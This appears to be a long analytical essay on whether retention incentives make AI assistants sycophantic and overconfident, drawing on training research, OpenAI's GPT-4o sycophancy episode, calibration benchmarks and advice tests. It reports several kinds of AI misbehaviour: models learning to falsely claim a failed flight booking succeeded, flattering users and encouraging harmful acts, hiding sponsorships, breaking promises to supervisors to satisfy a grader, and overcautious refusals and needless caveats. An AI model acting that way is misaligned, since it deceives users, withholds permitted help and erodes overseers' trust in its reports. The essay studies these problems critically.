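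Calling users the "product" is a stretch when nobody is selling their attention, though, and LawZero's argument is weaker where users can check the answer. Companies also don't always rely on the cheapest signal, and they do pay for some expensive checks. In its post, OpenAI admitted that an update earlier in 2025 had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and promised to measure long-term usefulness, not only whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also described working with more than 90 physicians on standards for judging complex conversations, but did not say how much such judgments would count when they conflicted with what brings users back.

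## How can a goal of keeping users change what a model says?

A company that wants to keep users could simply tell its model to sound sure of itself. The same goal can also affect what the model says through the ratings used in training, the automatic scorers that imitate those ratings, the tests that decide which version to release, and the instructions about tone. Most of these routes can produce a flattering or overconfident assistant even if nobody at the company wanted one.

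### Training on what users like

A chatbot starts as a *base model*, which has been trained on a huge collection of writing to continue text. Companies then put it through *post-training*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. A company first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then it has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. These scores are called *reward signals*. OpenAI weights and combines several, including scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

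Training can turn a small bias in the reward scores into a strong tendency in a model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train on people's preferences. In the paper's idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where *r* is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the company optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

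Suppose Suzy tells a chatbot that she should claim her pension now, and she is wrong. Before this training, the model would agree with her 20% of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0, the trained model will agree 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. If correction earned the higher reward, the same training would make the model agree less. If the base model almost never agreed with her, it would still rarely agree after training at these values of β.

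How much a goal of keeping users changes what a model says depends a lot on whether raters reward agreement with people who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. This is a much weaker preference for flattery than people usually assume.

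The result from Chatbot Arena, a site where ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions, is more worrying than the average. The gap there was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. It was minus 2.3 in the collection with the smallest overall gap, whose annotators came from five countries. A company's own users are probably more like the Chatbot Arena voters. When they give a thumbs-up, they are always rating an answer to their own prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

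Some deference to users appears before post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. Even the base models shifted toward a wrong answer when the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B," and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But when the user challenged an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did.

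If those results carry over to commercial assistants, a chatbot might lean toward Suzy's plan because of how people write, and abandon a correct objection because of post-training. Both could happen even if the company didn't need subscribers. OLMo 2, one of the models that gave in, comes from a nonprofit research institute.

### Reward models that mark down doubt

People can't rate every answer, so companies often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers raters would like. Its scores then guide the assistant's training. If raters dislike hedging, the reward model can score hedged answers lower, which can teach the assistant to hedge less across millions of answers.

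*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words that stress certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters similarly marked down doubt but did not particularly favor extra certainty. Training on such scores should therefore produce plain statements more than emphatic ones. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared identical answers with different confidence scores attached. The reward models rated an answer higher when its attached confidence score was higher, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected that answer.

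The problem persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Adding the hedge to right answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

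Fein and colleagues' hedge is almost the same as the one that made human advisers less credible in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, but people in those experiments readily accepted percentages and ranges. Reward models might therefore penalize one way of expressing doubt more than doubt itself, though the experiment with confidence scores suggests that the bias extends beyond a single phrase.

This fault seems fairly easy to repair. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models favored direct answers on questions where they could already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and favored hedged answers on the rest. But a company has to notice the bias before it can fix it, and it has less reason to look for it if its users enjoy the confident tone.

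This can happen without anyone intending it, and the original raters may be paid workers rather than subscribers. Other causes of overconfidence have even less to do with revenue. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes one of them, benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. The training method also matters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that training a small model to imitate correct answers kept it well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and preference training on the same data made its calibration worse.

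Companies can also train a model by having an AI judge score its answers against written criteria, and well-meant criteria that ask for supportiveness might produce a model that agrees too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with criteria that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with one trained with criteria that suppressed them. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they chose values at random, emphasizing them sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

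### Releasing the version that people come back to

An *A/B test* gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. Suppose a company tests several versions of an assistant that are equally accurate but differ in how sure they sound. If people return slightly more often to the one that sounds surest and the company releases it, the test has selected for confidence, even if the engineers were only trying to improve the assistant's coding. If five updates each raised stated confidence by two points, the assistant would become ten points more confident without anyone intending it.

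A test lasting only a few weeks would also record many of the users attracted by exaggerated confidence, but almost none of those who leave later, after discovering that the advice was wrong.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests what a measure of engagement might reward. Many of its participants used chatbots very heavily. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or ascribed grand significance were among the best predictors of a longer remaining conversation. This is only a correlation, and people who are already absorbed may both write more and draw out such messages. But a company that counted longer conversations as successes would include these conversations.

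### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

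Giving users' ratings more weight can change what a model says. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives 1.0 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.4 to one that agrees, while users' ratings give 0.2 to the correction and 1.0 to the agreement. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the correction scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.58. At 50%, the agreement scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, even though neither signal has changed. An engineer could have good reasons for giving users' ratings more weight, such as seeing that thumbs-down ratings usually identify real mistakes.

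OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' impressions. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

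OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored it over the weekend and, late on Sunday, changed its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' judgment, and block future releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good.

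OpenAI has acknowledged that training on users' approval probably contributed to sycophancy, and that users' approval then helped the model get released. It did not say that it chose the model to increase retention. OpenAI says its A/B tests look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", but it doesn't say what the usage patterns showed in this case.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported on the winning version, which OpenAI staff called HH. Four unnamed employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. If they are right, this is the closest thing to direct evidence that a flattering assistant keeps users. But the article doesn't give the size of the difference, and HH differed from the other versions in more than flattery, so something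 else may have brought people back.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but if the employees are right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than it acknowledged.

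In the article, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, which was controversial inside the company at the time. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, confirmed that the company pays attention to return visits. OpenAI therefore acknowledges measuring retention, but only the unnamed employees connect it to the choice of HH.

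Lambert argues that the episode was a training and evaluation error, and that people are too quick to see malice in it. Lambert talked to leading people who train models' behavior at several AI companies, and reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This may well be true, but retention could still affect what a model says if the people who choose between versions consider it.

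### The backlash was market pressure too

Many users hated the update and complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. It told one user, who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. OpenAI withdrew the model within days. The need to keep users can encourage flattery, but here it also helped to end it by giving the company a commercial reason to listen to complaints.

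This is encouraging, but the flattery was unusually easy to spot. Anyone could see that a soggy cereal cafe was a bad idea and share ChatGPT's praise for it as a joke. If ChatGPT had instead become ten percentage points too confident about when to claim a pension, no single answer would have looked ridiculous. The correction was also incomplete. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had listed that version among the updates that made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

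Some users pushed in the opposite direction after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default that August. GPT-5 was less validating and better at resisting delusional thinking, but they found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal would give staff a reason to favor a warmer version if tests showed that people returned to it more, although they could also attract people without flattery by making the assistant faster or more accurate.

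### Tone, memory and offers to continue

Someone usually intends the immediate effect of an instruction about tone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a system prompt change in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. A person chose that tone, though perhaps only because it was more pleasant to read. The warmer tone could also have made people trust shaky answers more, without anyone planning it.

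Users' preferences can also affect the balance between confidence and accuracy without any instruction about wording. According to the same notes, OpenAI that month shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer at its standard and light settings, because users preferred faster responses. If less thinking makes a model wrong more often while it sounds just as sure, it becomes more overconfident. OpenAI says it looks for the best balance between quality and speed, but it doesn't report in the notes what happened to accuracy.

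Many assistants end their answers by offering to do more. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper about people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, describes these offers and affirming the user's view as parts of a pattern that sustains engagement. Some offers are still worth accepting, such as when a chatbot tells Suzy the break-even age and then offers to work through her spouse's situation.

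Some of ChatGPT's offers were less defensible. On March 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was reducing "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…". It didn't explain why the model used such phrasing. The model may have learned it from training on conversations that users liked or continued, or from the many web pages written this way. The decision to reduce the teasers is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't want as many messages as possible, which makes sense when subscribers pay a flat fee.

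Memory is another feature that can unintentionally make a model more sycophantic. A company might add it because an assistant that knows its user is more helpful, and perhaps also harder to leave. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

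### Did fewer caveats make GPT-5.3 Instant overconfident?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, as an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) presents it as a response to complaints that the previous model refused questions it could safely answer, sounded preachy and added needless caveats. OpenAI deliberately changed the model's wording to please users. This could lead to hype if the change removes caveats that tell people how uncertain an answer is.

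But many of the caveats had nothing to do with how likely the answer was to be right, so cutting them doesn't affect calibration. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The old model begins with a long explanation of what it won't calculate for safety reasons, while the new one asks for details such as the arrow's speed. In another, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the old model opens by assuring them that they aren't broken.

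The old model's caution also didn't stop it from being confidently wrong. When asked about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason, it named a deal from the previous offseason. The new model named a more recent deal.

The new model's answer about San Francisco also has faults, although OpenAI published it as an example of improved style. The old model's reassurance is gone, but the new answer still flatters the user with the claim that dating there is harder for "high-quality people." It presents this as fact, along with the claim that finding love after leaving is a very common pattern, and gives no evidence for either.

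OpenAI reported fewer *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact, on questions in higher-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance. The rate fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web and by 19.7% when it couldn't. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it fell by 22.5% and 9.6%, respectively. These are relative changes, and the announcement doesn't include the underlying rates.

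A model can become more accurate and worse calibrated at the same time. Suppose the old model got 80 out of 100 tax questions right and sounded 80% sure, which is perfect calibration. With 19.7% fewer errors, the new model would get about 84 right. If it sounded 84% sure, it would still be well calibrated, but if losing its caveats made it sound 95% sure, it would be overconfident by 11 points. The hallucination figures would be the same either way.

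OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI scores against detailed criteria.

| HealthBench measure | Change from GPT-5.2 Instant |
|---|---|
| Overall score | Down 1.3 points, from 55.4% to 54.1% |
| Hedging where uncertainty can't be removed | Up 4.0 |
| Asking for context when important information is missing | Up 4.4 |
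| Seeking context before referring the user elsewhere | Down 10.1 |
| Accuracy where local healthcare might matter but this isn't obvious | Down 5.5 |

The improvement in hedging is evidence against the idea that fewer caveats meant more hype, at least for health. The last two rows are less reassuring because they concern easily overlooked details of the user's situation, much like the health of Suzy's spouse. None of these figures measures calibration, so to settle the question, OpenAI would have to run both models on the same large set of questions and compare their stated confidence with their accuracy.

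### Experiments that train models to win approval

OpenAI changed many things at once in both releases, so neither release shows the effect of a single incentive. Researchers can isolate an incentive in the laboratory, though their experimental setups differ somewhat from a commercial assistant.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a flight, for example, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, though nobody had told it to lie. Like the buyer of a credence good, the user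 rated the service without knowing whether it had worked.

In another setting, people confided that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some rated the assistant highly if it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from clues in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no difference because they didn't contain those clues. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

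The experiment's setup made these alarming results likely. The researchers chose situations in which simulated users rewarded bad behavior, and they call one of the settings unrealistic. They also trained mainly for approval, whereas OpenAI combines users' ratings with other signals. The experiment shows that training on approval alone can lead a model to deceive, but it can't show how often this happens in a commercial product.

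*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes an experiment in which models competed for an audience. Two open models, versions of Qwen and Llama with about eight billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people each compared two messages and picked one, and the researchers trained the model on the one most of them preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. Another AI model then checked their messages for faults.

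The table gives results for the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
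| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Faults became more common in five of the six rows. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and the encouragement of harmful behavior, and with those included, nine of the ten results were increases. Some were small. Llama's sales pitches contained about three more misrepresentations per thousand. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales.

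The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had chosen them 55.9% of the time, so it predicted people's overall preference well in this case. However, the models were writing advertisements for strangers, and their success didn't depend on anyone coming back. The experiment is therefore more relevant to the sort of promotion that sold Raging Bull's trading tips than to an assistant that advises the same person for years.

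A third experiment used a model much closer to a commercial one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied unfinished versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different stages of a training run. They wanted to know whether training had taught the model to do what its grader rewards even when its developers want something else. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training.)

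The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For the early version, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy taught that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 points to 78.

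This matters for assistants that learn from users' ratings, because a developer might write a rule that demands honesty and still end up with a model that seeks approval. But Højmark and colleagues didn't test this case. Their versions of o3 had received no safety training, the tasks mainly involved coding, and the grader in the documents was an automated process rather than a subscriber. A comparable test for advice would tell one copy of an assistant that users reward certainty and another that they reward admitted doubt, then check whether their answers to Suzy about her pension differed.

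## Are today's assistants overconfident, and is revenue the cause?

Some current assistants are badly overconfident and others hardly at all, even when the same company makes both. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence in each answer. Some questions needed exact arithmetic, and others required tracking objects, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom. The rest asked for a particular word from a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the color of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. The researchers kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training.

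| Who answered | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| A random guesser who says "25% sure" every time | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Flash-Lite did worse even than a model that gives "50%" for everything, which would score 0.25. It usually gave a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%, and it was far too confident on questions about moving objects and words in books. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

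Within each company's range, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. Flash-Lite was less well calibrated than Google's older Gemini 2.5 models, so newer models were not always better calibrated.

These scores probably make the assistants look better than they are, because the models gave percentages only when asked. Suzy is unlikely to ask, and a model that would honestly answer "60%" could still write "claim now" without any caveat.

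### Wrong answers or no answer

Another way to test for overconfidence is to see whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to declined ones, among the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100. At a hallucination rate of 86%, it answers 26 of the other 30 wrongly and declines four. At 4%, it answers one wrongly and declines 29.

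In June 2026, GPT-5.5's rate was 86%, Claude Fable 5's was 48% and Claude Opus 4.8's was 36%, according to figures quoted in arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis puts two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, at 4%. The company revised the questions in October, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the revision probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

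There has been progress on the balance of right and wrong answers too. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now gets 79% right. (A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.)

### Tests of money, health and legal advice

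The largest recent test of financial advice comes from Saturn, a British firm that sells AI tools to financial advisers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about matters such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, five times each. The 17 models still in use passed 43% of the time overall and 12% of the time on hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures.

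| Models | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (paid), the best overall | 39% |
| Paid models on average | 49% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), the best free model | 56% |
| Free models on average | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |

Saturn marked strictly. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and more than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. Saturn's customers are financial advisers, so it has something to gain from bad results. Randall gives no score for human advisers on the same questions.

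Omissions can still do serious harm, as when Suzy's chatbot leaves out her spouse's health. Saturn also observed that wrong answers came in the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones. If so, users couldn't tell from the tone which answers to check. But this is an impression of the writing, and Saturn's failure rates don't measure how much confidence the answers expressed.

*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a more favorable assessment by University of Georgia researchers, who gave seven chatbots three scenarios and judged the advice sound overall. All seven suggested withdrawing 4% of retirement savings a year, a traditional rule of thumb. They agreed less about emergency savings. Claude suggested $37,500, around $10,000 more than the average of the others, and ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek told women and African Americans to save more than white men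 in the same position. A user who consults only one chatbot wouldn't know that another would give a different figure.

In Britain, the consumer group Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools and had its experts mark the answers. Perplexity came top with 71%, ChatGPT got 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%, according to Ashfords' *AI tools giving risky consumer advice, warns Which?* (2025). UK Tech News (2025) reports that Which? complained the chatbots consistently sounded "overconfident". The tests date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

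One of the questions, which is worth repeating on every new model, was how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. National Technology's *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’* reports that ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. The test can't identify the cause, because an adviser might let such a mistake pass to please the user or might not notice it.

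### What flattering answers do to users

The best evidence that flattery could keep users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 models, when given ordinary requests for personal advice, endorsed what a user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. In disputes where readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the poster was at fault, the models said the poster was not at fault 51% of the time.

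Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a dispute and imagined themselves in it. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed their actions and others got one that didn't.

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

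This supports the first link in Jain's chain better than the studies of human advisers do, because participants were asked about returning to an AI. But it is easy to say at the end of an experiment that you would return, and nobody checked whether these people did. The chatbot also gave them approval in a quarrel, which is different from expressing certainty about a pension.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found no sign that a company would gain by making its assistant more flattering than it already is. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions and tested how often each version stuck to the truth when a user kept pushing a wrong answer.

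| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy ahead of agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement ahead of accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its comments on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The two flattering versions, one of them only mildly flattering, got no better ratings than the model without instructions. With only about 50 people per version in each study, small differences could have gone unnoticed.

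If this holds for other assistants, a company that cares about ratings has little reason to add flattery but does have a reason to keep the flattery its assistant already produces. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the company wouldn't have to do anything.

Flattery can also make users overconfident. Naveed and Fain cite a 2025 study by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, in which political conversations with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme views and more certainty about them. In Naveed and Fain's own study, the accurate version was more likely than the uninstructed one to make people less confident in their opinions, though it didn't change those opinions more often. People may see that loss of confidence as bad service, even when it is the most useful thing an adviser could give them.

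*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants and real money at stake. Participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They were more likely to follow ChatGPT's recommendations and were more satisfied with them. Yet when people could choose an adviser beforehand, most picked the professional.

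People seem to like ChatGPT's advice more than they expect to, which would help a company keep them once they have tried it. Merkle didn't vary how certain the advice sounded, so certainty may have had nothing to do with why people liked it. The preference for ChatGPT weakened when participants saw how the investments were doing along the way. Merkle's explanation is that these results distracted people from the quality of the recommendation. Short-term gains and losses can be a poor guide to that quality.

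### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

In February, researchers at MIT and the University of Washington published *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a simulation to examine whether flattery could lead even someone who makes no reasoning errors into a false belief. Rijo (2026) reported on it in August in *Always-sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*.

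The simulated user starts out 50% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure of "yes", she says "yes" 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two new pieces of evidence, each of which points toward the truth 60% of the time.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just gave, and makes it up if necessary.
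4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to do it, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Each report multiplies the simulated user's odds by 1.5 toward the answer it supports. If she starts at 50%, she becomes over 99% sure of the false answer once she has received 12 more reports for it than for the true one. They call this a catastrophic spiral.

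The 50% in the headline applies to a chatbot that flatters in every round. The user then gets no real evidence, so they settle on a belief by chance, and half the time it is the false one. Spirals were less common with less flattery, but even a chatbot that flattered in one round out of ten caused significantly more of them than an impartial one.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helped but didn't solve the problem. When the user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A flattering chatbot that reports only true evidence can support the belief whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). As long as the user keeps voicing that belief, her confidence in it tends to grow, although everything she hears is true.

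Warning the user about flattery also helped, because she could then estimate how sycophantic the chatbot was and discount what it told her. But when the chatbot flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped believing it. A chatbot that flattered using only true statements was more dangerous to a warned user than one that lied, probably because a biased selection of facts is harder to detect.

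A chatbot could mislead Suzy in the same way by giving her only true reasons to claim early and never mentioning her spouse, and fact-checking its statements would not catch the omission.

The simulation leaves out a lot that protects real people. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot, and hears about only one topic for 100 rounds. The simulation also assumes the flattery, so it can't show whether a company's revenue causes it.

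### When a sponsor gives the instructions

An adviser can also serve someone else's interest without being overconfident. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the sponsored flights mentioned earlier. The models played a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and their instructions suggested favoring those airlines but didn't require it.

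The tests cover seven situations. An assistant might recommend the more expensive of two equal products, interrupt a purchase to promote a rival, or describe the sponsor's product in glowing terms. It might hide the sponsorship or a drawback such as the price. It might send the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself, or promote something harmful.

| What the assistant did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
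|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight at almost twice the price | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Described the sponsored flight more favorably | 93–97% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 0–4% |
| Didn't disclose the sponsorship | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Suggested a sponsored payday lender to someone in financial trouble | 60% or more | 60% or more | 60% or more | 0–1% |

The ranges cover richer and poorer users and different amounts of reasoning. The second and third rows count only cases where the assistant brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about. No model was best at everything. Claude almost never suggested the lender, but it was the worst of the four at disclosing sponsorship.

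On average, models recommended the expensive flight to richer users 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. Most models became more helpful when told to consider only the customer's interest. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became less helpful under that instruction, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. A perfectly calibrated model could have done most of what they recorded, because it can choose the more expensive flight without getting any facts wrong. A model can also be wildly overconfident about tax when no sponsor is involved. The remedies differ too. A company can stop a sponsored recommendation by deleting a line from the instructions, but that doesn't work for overconfidence that comes from training.

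Users may be able to protect themselves against sponsors. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated four of the experiments on 12 models and found that, except with harmful products, a short request from the user removed the sponsor's influence on every model. But only a user who suspects a sponsor would think to make the request.

Undisclosed promotion affects people's choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants pick an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored, and people chose these nearly three times as often when a chatbot promoted them.

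The incentives in these experiments resemble commissions more than subscriptions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the need to keep users could restrain a company, because people who notice bad recommendations may abandon the whole service. That need would then protect users from more blatant bias but do little about errors they can't see.

### Confident errors without a commercial motive

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer the main rival to Jain's explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that confident errors would arise even if no company needed to keep users.

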